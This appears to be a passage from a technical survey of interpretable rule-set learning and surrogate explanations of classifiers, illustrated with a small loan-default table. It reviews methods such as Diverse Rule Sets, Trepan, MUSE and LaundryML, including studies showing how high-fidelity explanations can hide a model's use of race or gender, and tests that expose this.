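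Zhang and Gionis replaced the seven weights with one. Their method, Diverse Rule Sets, scores each rule for quality and each pair of rules for distance, and searches for a set in which both are high.

The quality of a rule R is

q(R) = √p × K,

where p is the number of covered cases that have the predicted label. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mix of classes among the covered cases departs from the mix in the whole table. For each class, one multiplies its share s among the covered cases by log₂(s/t), where t is its share in the whole table, and then adds up the results. If the predicted class is no more common among the covered cases than overall, the quality is zero.

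For "A", K = 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1, the same one-bit gain as in RIPPER's score. "A" covers five defaulters, so its quality is √5, or about 2.24. The same calculation gives 2 for "B" and √2, or about 1.41, for "C and D". "C" alone again scores 0.

The distance between two rules is the Jaccard distance between their coverages:

d = 1 − (cases under both rules) / (cases under at least one of them).

The distance between two rules is 0 if they cover exactly the same cases and 1 if they share none. The rules "A" and "B" together cover five people and share four of them, so their distance is 0.2. The rules "A" and "C and D" together cover six people and share only P5, so their distance is 0.83. The rules "B" and "C and D" share no one, so their distance is 1.

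The score of a rule set is Q + λd, where Q is the sum of the rules' qualities, d is the sum of the distances between all pairs of rules, and λ is the weight given to diversity. With two rules allowed, the main options for the loan table score as follows.

| Rule set | Q | d | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B | 4.24 | 0.20 | **4.24** | 4.44 | 4.64 |
| A, or C and D | 3.65 | 0.83 | 3.65 | **4.48** | 5.32 |
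| B, or C and D | 3.41 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 4.41 | **5.41** |

Without a reward for diversity, the best pair of rules is "A, or B", but "B" covers nobody whom "A" misses, and neither covers P6. Once λ exceeds about 0.93, the best pair is "A, or C and D", which covers all six defaulters.

Above about 1.42, the best pair is "B, or C and D". It gets all twelve people right, as the previous pair did, and its only advantage is that P5 no longer falls under two rules. But the reader now sees high debt instead of missed payments as the main sign of default, and the prediction for the thirteenth applicant, who had only missed a payment, changes from "will default" to "will repay". So a setting meant to control redundancy can also change what the reader concludes about the borrowers.

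### Building the set greedily

Zhang and Gionis add one rule at a time instead of comparing all combinations, each time picking the rule with the highest ½Q + λd. They halve Q because a new rule's quality counts in full immediately, while its distances to later rules count only once those rules are added. Without the halving, the early steps would give too little weight to diversity.

At λ = 2, the greedy algorithm starts with "A", because "A" has the highest quality and there are no distances to count with only one rule. Adding "B" would then contribute 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, while "C and D" would contribute 0.71 + 1.67 = 2.37. The algorithm therefore returns "A, or C and D", which scores 5.32, although the best pair scores 5.41. Increasing λ wouldn't help, since the algorithm would still start with "A".

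Greedy selection loses little here, and its result always has at least half the score of the best set with the same number of rules. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a larger fraction for scores of this general form. The score has no large constants, so an empty rule set gets zero.

The guarantee covers only the rules that the algorithm considers, which it draws at random, with a fresh batch before each step. In the version that Zhang and Gionis used for their experiments, the chance of drawing a rule is proportional to

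(uncovered positives it covers) × (uncovered negatives it avoids + already covered cases it avoids).

Here, "covered" means covered by a rule chosen so far. After the algorithm picks "A", the only uncovered defaulter is P6. "C and D" covers P6, avoids all six repayers, and avoids four of the five people that "A" covers, so its weight is 1 × (6 + 4) = 10. "C" and "D" alone each have a weight of 8. Every other rule, including "B", has a weight of 0 because it covers no new defaulter.

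The program can draw rules with these chances without listing every rule. It picks an uncovered positive case and a case to avoid, then takes a random combination of the positive case's attributes that the other case doesn't fully match. For P6 and N1, the possible combinations are "D" and "C and D"; "C" alone is excluded because N1 also has C. The chance of picking a pair is proportional to the number of combinations it allows.

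The factor of two doesn't apply to this first run because each step has different candidates. The algorithm therefore runs the greedy selection again on all the rules it has drawn and returns whichever result scores higher. By default, it stops adding rules when a new one would cover less than 1% more of the positives.

### How the method did

Zhang and Gionis compared Diverse Rule Sets on five datasets with three other methods, including CBA, an older method that selects from frequent rules. The results on *Cardio*, which has 2,126 records in three classes, show the strength of their approach and its main weakness.

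| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Records under more than one rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Rule Sets | 48 | 9.3 | 81 | 0.78 |
| CBA | 100 | 4.8 | 1,424 | 0.68 |
| CN2 | 48 | 3.9 | 1,695 | 0.56 |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 3 | 1.0 | 1,377 | 0.50 |

Diverse Rule Sets had the best AUC and by far the least overlap. But its 48 rules have about nine conditions each, or roughly 450 in total, which is more than twice as many as CN2's and more than most people would call simple. Zhang and Gionis acknowledge that their method needs more conditions to make the rules diverse. They suggest a smaller λ, which makes quality dominate and so favours rules with broad coverage.

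The comparison is somewhat unfair to Interpretable Decision Sets. Its code was so slow that Zhang and Gionis could give it at most a few hundred candidates, and they have no results for it on the two largest datasets. They also had trouble tuning its seven weights.

On *avila*, which has 16,348 records, Diverse Rule Sets returned three rules with no overlap and an AUC of 0.50, so rules can have no overlap and still predict no better than chance. The dataset was also hard for CN2, which reached only 0.53 with about 100 rules.

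Zhang and Gionis also argue that a moderate amount of diversity improves prediction. On *cardio*, the AUC was 0.66 at λ = 0 and 0.78 when they set λ to the average quality of a sample of rules. But the number of rules also rose from 22 to 46, which alone could explain the improvement. The result on *anuran* is better evidence, because the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.88 while the number of rules grew only from 32 to 41. Setting λ to the highest quality in the sample, as they did in the main comparison, gave slightly lower AUCs on both datasets than the average did.

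Adding up distances between pairs can also understate how much the rules overlap. On *cardio*, CN2's rules had a nearly perfect average distance of 0.98, although about 80% of the records were covered by more than one rule. With 48 rules there are 1,128 pairs, and a record covered by exactly two rules lowers the distance for only one of them. Zhang and Gionis recognise that average distance can mislead when there are many small rules, and they prefer to count the records covered by more than one rule, but their algorithm still maximises the sum of distances.

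The random draw may therefore account for much of the low overlap between rules, because it directly favors cases that are not yet covered. On *cardio*, the rule sets from the first run, which uses fresh candidates at every step, had an average of 35 overlapping records, compared with 81 for the final sets, which could also come from the second run. *Concise and interpretable multi-label rule sets* (2022) also combines quality, diversity, sampled rules and a factor-2 guarantee, but for cases that can have several labels, such as an article about both politics and sport.

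### Maximising coverage under a cap on overlap

A rule set can also avoid overlap by covering few cases. Antony and colleagues found that, on average across twelve datasets, the rules from Interpretable Decision Sets covered only 35% of cases and RIPPER's covered 31%. Both methods assigned the default class to the rest. On the *Adult* income data, the rules from Interpretable Decision Sets covered just 6% of people, yet the accuracy was 81%, most of which must have come from the default class.

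Their alternative, CDPR, tries to cover as many cases as possible within limits the user sets. These limits are a minimum accuracy for each rule, a maximum number of conditions per rule, a maximum number of rules, and a maximum share of one rule's cases that another rule may also cover.

GRA, one of the two proposed algorithms, repeatedly takes the rule with the largest coverage and deletes every remaining candidate whose overlap with it exceeds a set cap. Suppose that rules for the loan table must be at least 90% accurate, the cap is 40%, and two rules are allowed. GRA takes "A" and deletes "B", because "A" covers all of its cases. It also deletes "C and D", because "A" covers P5, one of that rule's two cases. No candidates remain, so P6 is left uncovered, although "B" and "C and D" together would cover all six defaulters without overlapping.

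Antony and colleagues give a guarantee for GRA. If β is the overlap cap, γ is the maximum number of rules, and each chosen rule would force the deletion of at least d others, they claim that GRA reaches at least this share of the best possible coverage:

1 − (1 − (1 − β) / (γ(1 + dβ)))^γ.

The proof assumes that GRA picks as many rules as the best set contains, but deletions can prevent this. For example, one rule might cover 104 cases and four others 103 each, with each of the four sharing 26 cases with the large rule and none with the other three. If the overlap cap is 25% and four rules are allowed, GRA takes the large rule, deletes the others because 26/103 is just over 25%, and stops. It covers 104 cases, while the other four rules together cover 412. GRA therefore reaches only about 25% of the best coverage, below the 33% given by the formula, so the guarantee needs an extra condition.

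The other algorithm, GDY, is faster and replaces the cap with a penalty. It maximises coverage + λ(N − average overlap), and Antony and colleagues show that it gets at least a quarter of the best score. Here too a constant, λN, makes the guarantee nearly uninformative. Any single rule scores at least λN, and no rule set can score more than (1 + λ)N. In their experiments λ was at least 1, so any single rule would have reached at least half of the best score.

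In experiments, GRA's rules covered 97% of cases on average and GDY's covered 91%, with about seven rules and at most four conditions per rule. Their average accuracy was 85% and 84%, respectively, compared with 82% for Interpretable Decision Sets and 80% for RIPPER. DefragTrees, a method that simplifies a collection of decision trees, covered 90% of cases, but its longest rules averaged ten conditions and its accuracy was 76%.

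Low coverage isn't always a defect, though. The perfect answers for the loan table cover half of the applicants because they describe only the defaulters. Reaching 97% coverage on such a table requires rules for both classes, which can again conflict. Antony and colleagues let the user choose the tie-break. They tried generous overlap caps, between 40% and 80%, and reported accuracy, coverage and size but not how much the final rules overlapped. They also discuss Diverse Rule Sets but don't include it in the comparison, so it is unclear which method gives less redundant rules.

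### Rules for different cases can use the same attributes

All these measures compare the cases that rules cover, regardless of which attributes the rules test. "Income below 20,000" and "income above 200,000" both test income, but their distance is always 1 because they can never cover the same person. "A" and "C and D" have no attribute in common, but both cover P5.

The two kinds of difference can conflict. If two rules test no attributes in common, some possible case meets both, unless the attributes constrain one another. "B" and "C and D" have no applicants in common only because none of the twelve had high debt, a new account and irregular income together. So two rules that can never apply to the same case must normally share an attribute. Decision trees are the extreme example, since their paths never overlap and all start with the same test.

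Ensuring variety in the attributes takes a separate requirement. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) imposes one on a model made of several small decision trees. Once a tree has used an attribute, no later tree may use it. A final step gives each tree's endpoints a weight, and the prediction depends on the sum of the weights that apply, so the model is not a plain rule set.

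On twelve datasets, mostly medical, this restriction had little effect on prediction or model length. Krishnamoorthy's models averaged an AUC of 0.830 and 72 conditions, compared with 0.831 and 78 for RuleFit, a method that lets rules reuse attributes. On the largest dataset, however, Krishnamoorthy's model had 442 conditions and RuleFit's had 152. The restriction may also be unhelpful when an attribute matters in two different ways, for example if very young and very old borrowers both default often but for different reasons.

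Low overlap also doesn't make rules short. Changing the second rule in "A, or C and D" to "C and D and not A" removes the overlap, so P5 falls under one rule instead of two. Every prediction stays the same, but the reader has an extra condition to check. Siala and colleagues call a condition like "not A" globally redundant, because other rules for the same class already cover the cases it excludes. They found such conditions in decision trees, whose rules don't overlap. In classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, an average of 33% of the conditions were globally redundant. In trees from a program that searches for optimal ones, the average was 10% among trees with at least one globally redundant condition.

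## Distilling rules from a trained model, and whether they explain it

The methods so far learn from actual outcomes, such as who repaid a loan. If a lender already uses a model, any rule learner can instead train on the model's output for each applicant, and the rules it finds then describe the model. A simple model trained this way is usually called a *surrogate*.

Rudin would rather replace the lender's model than describe it, but an applicant can't replace the software the lender runs. Learning rules from the model is also practical, because the model can label as many cases as a rule learner needs. It labels each case immediately, even an invented one, whereas a lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays.

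Suppose from here on that the lender's model uses only A, so it predicts default for anyone who missed a payment. Its predictions are correct for everyone except P6, who it predicts will repay. A rule learner fitted to these predictions can return "A" alone, with a fidelity of 12/12.

### Querying the model on generated cases

A decision tree splits its cases at every test, so the tests near the bottom rest on very few of them. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this with an algorithm called Trepan, which describes a neural network by a tree and asks the network for more labels whenever it needs them. It works as follows:

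1. Trepan replaces the label of every training case with the network's output and starts with a tree that has a single endpoint.
2. It picks the endpoint with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there. This is where another test could improve the fidelity of the whole tree most.
3. It generates new cases that satisfy all the tests on the way to that endpoint, and the network labels them. In the experiments, each choice of a test used at least 1,000 cases, real and generated.
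4. It picks the test that best separates the network's two classes, and tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, which is true when at least m of n listed conditions are true.
5. It stops when nearly all the cases at each endpoint belong to one class or the tree has reached its size limit, which was 15 tests.

Trepan generates a case by drawing each attribute separately, using its frequencies in the training data. In the loan table, five of the twelve applicants have a missed payment (A) and four have high debt (B). About 19% of generated applicants would therefore have high debt without a missed payment, a combination that no real applicant has.

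| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Accuracy of C4.5, a standard tree learner | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the true labels, although the difference wasn't statistically significant on the promoter data. So a surrogate can be useful even to someone who only wants to know about the cases. The promoter tree is less convincing as a description of the network, because it agreed with the true labels more often than with the network's predictions.

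The trees were also small, with 9 to 12 tests on average, but a single m-of-n test can stand for several ordinary rules. "At least two of A, C and D" stands for three: "A and C", "A and D", and "C and D". A test that requires at least three of six conditions stands for twenty such rules.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also grow a tree on generated cases, but they try to make them more realistic. Their program fits several overlapping clusters to the training data, then generates each case by picking a cluster at random and drawing each attribute independently within it. This keeps some of the correlations between attributes, because if a cluster contains mostly people with missed payments and high debt, the people generated from it will usually have both. The program can also draw directly from the part of a cluster that satisfies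 the tree's tests so far. An older method called "born-again trees" draws complete cases and discards those that fail the tests, so it runs short of cases deep in the tree.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those from CART, a standard tree learner, which they trained on the model's outputs for the real cases only. Their trees had higher fidelity on all twelve additional problems. For a model that classified prostate cancer cases, their tree's fidelity, measured as an F1 score, was 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART's. They also prove that with enough generated cases, their tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited cases. It doesn't necessarily converge to the model, since a tree with 31 nodes can't reproduce most models however many cases it learns from.

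The procedure can also give different trees for the same model. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model with 2,000 generated cases per test, two trees shared an average of 52% of their nodes. With 20,000 cases this rose to 67%, which is far better than the 25% for born-again trees.

One of these trees helped reveal a problem in the model it described, a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk from medical records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned low risk to anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician saw no medical connection but suggested that these patients had recently visited a doctor, who may have told them how to lower their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in both the records and the forest. If used to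 decide who gets preventive care, the forest would have directed it away from people who seem to have been at low risk only because they were already receiving it.

### A rule that holds around one case

An applicant may care only about her own result. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a rule that is enough to fix the model's output near one case. As long as the rule's conditions hold, changing the other attributes should almost never change the output. The method works with any model and guarantees with high probability that the rule meets the chosen level of reliability.

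For P1, who has A and B, the rule "A" is an anchor because the model still predicts default no matter how the program changes the other three attributes. The rule "B" is not an anchor. When the program keeps B fixed and draws A at its usual frequency, the model predicts default for only 5/12 of the altered cases. This result depends on how the program alters the cases. If it only picked other real applicants with high debt, "B" would pass, because the model predicts default for all of them.

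To describe the whole model, one can find anchors for many cases and keep a few that together cover as many of those cases as possible. In the loan table, "A" covers the five people whom the model rejects, and "not A" covers the seven whom it accepts. But an anchor gives only one sufficient reason for a decision. If the model rejected people for "A, or C and D", P5 could get either "A" or "C and D" as her anchor, and she wouldn't know from it that fixing that problem alone wouldn't be enough.

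### Rules in two levels

Someone responsible for a model often wants to know how it treats particular groups. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for this called MUSE. An outer condition defines a group, and inner rules describe the model's outputs within it. A doctor interested in exercise and smoking can ask for outer conditions on those two attributes and get separate rules for, say, smokers who don't exercise.

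MUSE extends Interpretable Decision Sets, and its score again combines several terms.

| Aim | What MUSE measures | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | covered cases where a rule's class differs from the model's output | minimises |
| Unambiguity | cases shared by pairs of rules | minimises |
| Unambiguity | cases that at least one rule covers | maximises |
| Interpretability | total number of conditions, outer and inner | minimises |
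| Interpretability | attributes that appear in both outer and inner conditions | minimises |
| Interpretability | number of rules, longest condition list, number of groups | caps (at 20, 7 and 5 in the experiments) |

The search is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score, but large constants in the score make this guarantee nearly meaningless, as they do for Interpretable Decision Sets.

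"Faithful" in the title means only that fidelity is high relative to other methods. On a neural network that diagnosed depression, MUSE needed an average of ten conditions per rule to reach a fidelity of about 80%, while the other methods needed at least twenty. So MUSE's rules are long and still fail to match the network's output for about one person in five.

In a user study, 33 people answered questions about what the network would do with certain patients. With MUSE's rules they got 94.5% right, compared with 89.2% for Interpretable Decision Sets and 83.7% for a method that produces rule lists. But an answer counted as right if it followed from the rules the person had seen. The study therefore measured how well people can read the rules, and would have given the same result even if the rules had been wrong about the network.

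Bastani and colleagues ran a similar study but also checked the answers against the models. For the diabetes forest, all four answers they could check were right according to the tree. For a rule list describing the same forest, three of four were right.

### Taking rules from the parts of a model

Random forests and similar models consist of trees, and each path through a tree is a rule. A forest may contain thousands of rules, many nearly identical, so the problem is choosing which to keep. RuleFit turns every partial or complete path into a candidate rule, then fits a weighted sum of the candidates with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. SIRUS keeps the rules that recur in many of the trees. It restricts thresholds to a few values, because otherwise "debt above 49%" and "debt above 50%" would count as different rules.

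Both methods use the forest mainly as a source of good candidate rules. RuleFit chooses its weights to predict the true labels, and SIRUS averages the estimates it makes from the data for each rule it keeps, so each produces a new classifier. Someone who wants to know why the original forest rejected her may find that the method didn't keep the rule responsible.

Some recent work also aims to replace opaque models with interpretable ones. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) state this goal in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, and define a procedure that takes the cases, their labels and an opaque model and returns an interpretable one. If the new model replaces the old one, fidelity no longer matters, and the new model should be judged like any other classifier.

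Another option for neural networks is to design the network so that people can read the rules directly from it, as Soegeng and colleagues did. This removes most of the guesswork but requires control over the training. A bank's customers, or a court that has bought a finished product, can work only with the model's outputs.

### Why a rule set can match the model for the wrong reason

In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) justify using a surrogate tree to explain a model. They argue that if the tree approximates the model well enough, any problem with the model should also be visible in the tree.

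The loan table gave one counterexample, and the model that uses only A gives a starker one. The rule set "B, or C and D" matches this model's output for everyone except P6. Its fidelity is 11/12, or 92%, even though it omits A and uses three attributes that the model doesn't. "B" alone also reaches 11/12, with P5 as its only mismatch. No rule set without A can exceed 11/12, because P5 and P6 differ only in A.

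A learner free to choose would have returned "A", which is shorter and has perfect fidelity. So high fidelity isn't always a coincidence, and the danger depends on the circumstances. One risk is that two attributes are nearly duplicates. If the records contained only P1 to P4 and the six repayers, columns A and B would be identical, and a learner would have no reason to prefer either. Another is that A is missing from the table, perhaps because the lender buys payment histories from a credit bureau and doesn't share them, or because someone left it out on purpose.

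Rudin makes the same objection, and her example shows that the error can also make a model look worse than it is. Models that predict rearrest typically use age and criminal record but not race. Since both are correlated with race, a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest for black defendants. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the model uses race directly.

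An attribute's absence from an extracted tree is weak evidence that the model ignores it. Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests to predict school grades, with gender as one of the attributes, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. The forests' average predictions for boys and girls differed by 0.49 points on a 20-point scale in those seven cases, and by 0.25 points in the other three.

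Bastani and colleagues call this difference the effect of changing the gender label, but the formula compares the predictions for male students with those for female students. The two groups may also differ in other attributes, such as past grades, so some or all of the 0.25 points could come from those differences. Neither the tree nor this comparison shows whether the three forests used gender.

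### Hiding race and gender from law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether high-fidelity rules can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. The task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students the 37 attributes in the records and asked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two attributes the students wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. The "black box" was itself a two-level rule set, so the researchers could show it to some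 of the students and find out what they thought of the actual model.

Next they used a modified version of MUSE to generate three explanations of this model. They kept race and gender out by removing every candidate condition that mentioned them, and added a reward for using the popular attributes. Finally, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

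| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four rows describe the same model. Leaving out race and gender changed the answer for most students, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations were only correlational. The students' written reasons also centred on race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between these two groups and the other two is too large for that.

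The fidelities were measured on held-out defendants, so they aren't just the result of overfitting to the training cases. The misleading rules matched the model's predictions so well because other attributes carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an extreme example in which two attributes are always equal. If the model uses the one people object to and the explanation uses the other, the fidelity is still 100%.

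They also give a condition for when this kind of deception is possible. A misleading explanation exists if

L + 2r + a ≤ t,

where t is the largest share of mismatches that the reader accepts, and L is the share for the best honest explanation. The term r is the share for the best model of any kind that avoids the forbidden attributes, and a is the extra error from having to describe that model in acceptable rules. The proof adds up the errors along the way from the honest explanation to the permitted model to its description. It assumes that readers judge a model by the attributes they see, which the experiment supports.

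For the lender's model with A forbidden, L is 0 because "A" is a perfect explanation. The best model without A makes one mismatch in twelve, so r is 1/12. Because "B" is a simple rule, a is 0. The condition therefore guarantees a misleading explanation for any reader who accepts two mismatches in twelve. Accepting one mismatch is enough here, since the formula is a cautious bound.

### Rule lists that look fairer than the model

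Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, study a company that wants to look fair to an auditor or to people who are suing it. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, modifies CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's three rules for Broward County. Instead of the true labels, it fits the model's outputs, and it searches for rule lists that minimise

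(1 − β) × mismatches + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Here unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction, and β sets how much weight the company gives to looking fair. The program lists 50 candidates for each setting, so the company can pick the most convenient one.

The team trained one random forest on the *Adult* income data and another on records of people charged with crimes in Florida. They then tried to explain the outputs to a separate "suing group". They chose the candidate explanation with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the forest's unfairness.

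| Dataset | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks attributes by influence placed gender second in the forest trained on the income dataset and last in the rule list. On the other dataset, race fell from fifth in the forest to thirteenth in the rule list.

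These fidelities are less impressive than the 98% in the bail experiment. The second rule list contradicts the forest for one person in four, which should make an auditor suspicious. The first is better, but about three quarters of the people in the income data have low incomes. A list that predicted "low" for everybody would probably agree with the forest most of the time, and it would have no unfairness.

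Aïvodji and colleagues also produced separate explanations for individuals, including 2,634 women for whom the income forest had given an unfavourable prediction. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same output as the forest and had zero unfairness among similar people. These requirements were easy to meet, because each list had to match the forest only for the woman herself, and a list that rejects everyone satisfies both. The result shows that agreement on a single case is almost no evidence about the model.

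A high-fidelity rule list can hide only a limited amount of this kind of unfairness. If the shares of a group favoured by the rule list and by the model differ, the two must disagree on at least that difference. The rule list's unfairness figure can therefore differ from the model's by at most the sum of the mismatch rates in the two groups. With groups of equal size and a fidelity of 98.2%, that is at most 3.6 percentage points. So if the model rejects women far more often than men, a rule list with very high fidelity will too.

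This partly supports the claim that a good approximation reflects the model's problems. High fidelity preserves statistics about the outputs, such as how many people in each group get a loan, but not the reasons for those outputs. This is why the bail explanations could have a fidelity of 98% and still fail to show that the model used race.

### Testing what the model relies on

The obvious reply is that fidelity should be measured on cases in which the correlations don't hold, not on ordinary ones. Trepan generates such cases to build its tree, although Craven and Shavlik measured its fidelity on real cases. The lender's model shows the effect of measuring fidelity on generated cases instead.

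| Test cases | Fidelity of "B" | Fidelity of "B, or C and D" |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve real applicants | 92% | 92% |
| Generated from two clusters (P1 to P4, and everyone else) | 92% | 79% |
| Generated with all attributes independent | 53% | 52% |

With independent attributes, both rule sets do little better than a coin toss, while "A" still gets 100%. The middle row imitates the approach of Bastani and colleagues. Everyone in the first cluster has both A and B, so the generated people do too, and "B" keeps its high fidelity. More realistic cases are less useful for distinguishing the attribute that the model uses from one that accompanies it.

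Unrealistic cases may include people who can't exist, such as someone who has missed a loan payment but never had a loan. A model's outputs for such people can be erratic, and a short rule set fitted to them has fewer conditions left for everyone else. A dishonest owner could also program the software to recognise implausible cases and give them innocent-looking outputs.

A more targeted test is to change one attribute of a real case and see whether the model's output changes. If P6 had missed a payment, the lender's model would switch from "repay" to "default". Changing her debt, the age of her account or her income has no effect. The results also limit how faithful a rule set can be if it omits that attribute. Such rules give the original and altered cases the same output, so whenever the model's output changes, they must disagree with the model on one of the two. If changing race alone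 flips the model's output for 20% of defendants, no rule set that omits race can have a fidelity above 90% on the original and altered cases combined.

Changing one attribute at a time can miss attributes that the model uses. If a model uses "A, or B", changing either attribute for P1 has no effect, because the other one is still sufficient. With four attributes one can try all sixteen profiles, but with 37 one has to choose which combinations to test. Changing an attribute also reveals only whether the model uses it directly. A model that relies on postcodes may treat racial groups very differently, even though changing a defendant's recorded race would not affect its output. To detect that difference, one has to compare the model's outputs for the groups, as Aïvodji and colleagues do.

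Interventions can also confirm what a surrogate suggests. When Bastani and colleagues checked the diabetes explanations against the forest, some of the questions were about interventions, such as whether getting a smoker to quit would lower the predicted risk. They changed the smoking attribute in generated cases and compared the forest's average outputs. This kind of check covers only the questions someone thought to ask, but it tests the model itself.

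Reporting fidelity on new data is the easiest remedy, but it is the weakest if the new data come from the same source. The bail explanations had 97% to 99% fidelity on held-out defendants because the correlations that made the explanations possible also held for those defendants. Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that fidelity tended to be slightly lower outside the suing group, but a slight drop is normal for any surrogate.

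Data from a different source are more informative. In the diabetes study, one healthcare provider recorded "mixed hyperlipidemia" for 2% of its patients and another for 19%, mostly because their reporting habits differed. A rule set that used one diagnosis code as a substitute for another could fail at the second provider. A drop in fidelity there means something is wrong with the explanation, but steady fidelity doesn't show that the explanation is right, because the correlation between the codes may hold at both providers.

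Readers can also do some of the testing themselves. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of the law students explore the bail model with MUSE, which showed on request how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, and a company trying to hide something wouldn't offer a tool that could include race in its explanations.

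All of these tests except a comparison of recorded outputs require the tester to run the model on cases they choose. A regulator may be able to demand that, but an applicant who receives a short rule set and a fidelity figure from the lender can't tell "A" from "B" by looking at them.

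## Offering several rival rule sets instead of one

Every method described so far returns a single rule set, even when two tie, as "A, or C and D" and "B, or C and D" do on the loan table. The program then picks one for a reason unrelated to lending, such as column order, and the lender never learns about the other. A credit officer might know that applicants often understate their debts, which is a good reason to prefer the rule about missed payments, but she can use this knowledge only if she sees both rule sets.

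One way to find rival rule sets is to train several models at once and penalise similarity between them. Another is to list every rule set that is good enough, then pick a few that differ.

### Training models that must differ

Ordinary training tends to blend rival rules. Ross and colleagues show this with training points whose x and y coordinates always have the same sign, so "x is positive" and "y is positive" both label every point correctly. An ordinary neural network learned a mixture of the two rules, which is more complicated than either and matches both poorly on points whose coordinates have different signs.

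The goal is to find a *maximal set* of models. Each model must fit the training labels almost perfectly, and every pair must be "locally independent". The set is maximal when no other accurate model is locally independent of all its members.

To see what local independence means, take one case and change all its attributes at random by tiny amounts, with no direction more likely than any other. Each model's output changes slightly. Two models are locally independent at that case if the change in one output gives no information about the change in the other. This turns out to be a question of geometry:

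1. A model's gradient lists how steeply its output rises with each attribute. For a tiny change δ, the output changes by about δ · g, where g is the gradient.
2. The random changes follow a normal distribution, so the changes in the two outputs do too. Their correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.
3. For such normally distributed quantities, zero correlation means independence. The models are therefore locally independent exactly when their gradients are at right angles.

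The information that the two changes share is −½ ln(1 − cos²), which is zero when the gradients are at a right angle and grows without limit as they line up. A model that responds only to missed payments has the gradient (1, 0), and one that responds only to debt has (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. A blend with the gradient (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with either.

Two models can also be locally independent while using the same attributes. For example, x + y and x − y have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

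To find such models, Ross and colleagues train M networks together and minimise

total prediction loss of the M models + λ × sum of cos² over all pairs of models,

averaged over the training cases. Squaring the cosine means that gradients in opposite directions also count as alike, which makes sense because each output would still reveal the other. In the experiments λ was 0.1. An earlier method by some of the same researchers trained one model after another and told each to avoid the attributes that the previous ones had used. It failed when the first model already used everything, which is why they now train all the models at once.

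### A test with four right answers

Ross and colleagues' larger test used eight attributes and four true functions, each depending on a different pair of attributes. The training data came only from the region where all four functions agree, so any one of them could predict every training label correctly. They then compared each trained model with each of the four functions separately over the whole space.

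| Accuracy on | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Function 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Function 3 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Function 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A model that had learned one of the functions would score close to 1.00 in that function's row. The decision tree was perfect in training but scored only 0.54 to 0.77 against the four functions. It mixed the functions, even though it could have used just two attributes and trees are supposed to be readable. With local independence training, four neural networks each came close to a different function.

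The method also worked fairly well on simple images of shapes, where the size, horizontal position and vertical position all predicted the label. Two of the three networks separated the two positions almost perfectly. The third relied mostly on size but didn't fit all the training labels, so the penalty can reduce accuracy when the answers are hard to separate.

One limitation is that M must be chosen in advance. It can't exceed the number of attributes, which is the largest number of directions that can all be at right angles to one another. If M is too high, the training accuracy of some models tends to drop, which gives some warning.

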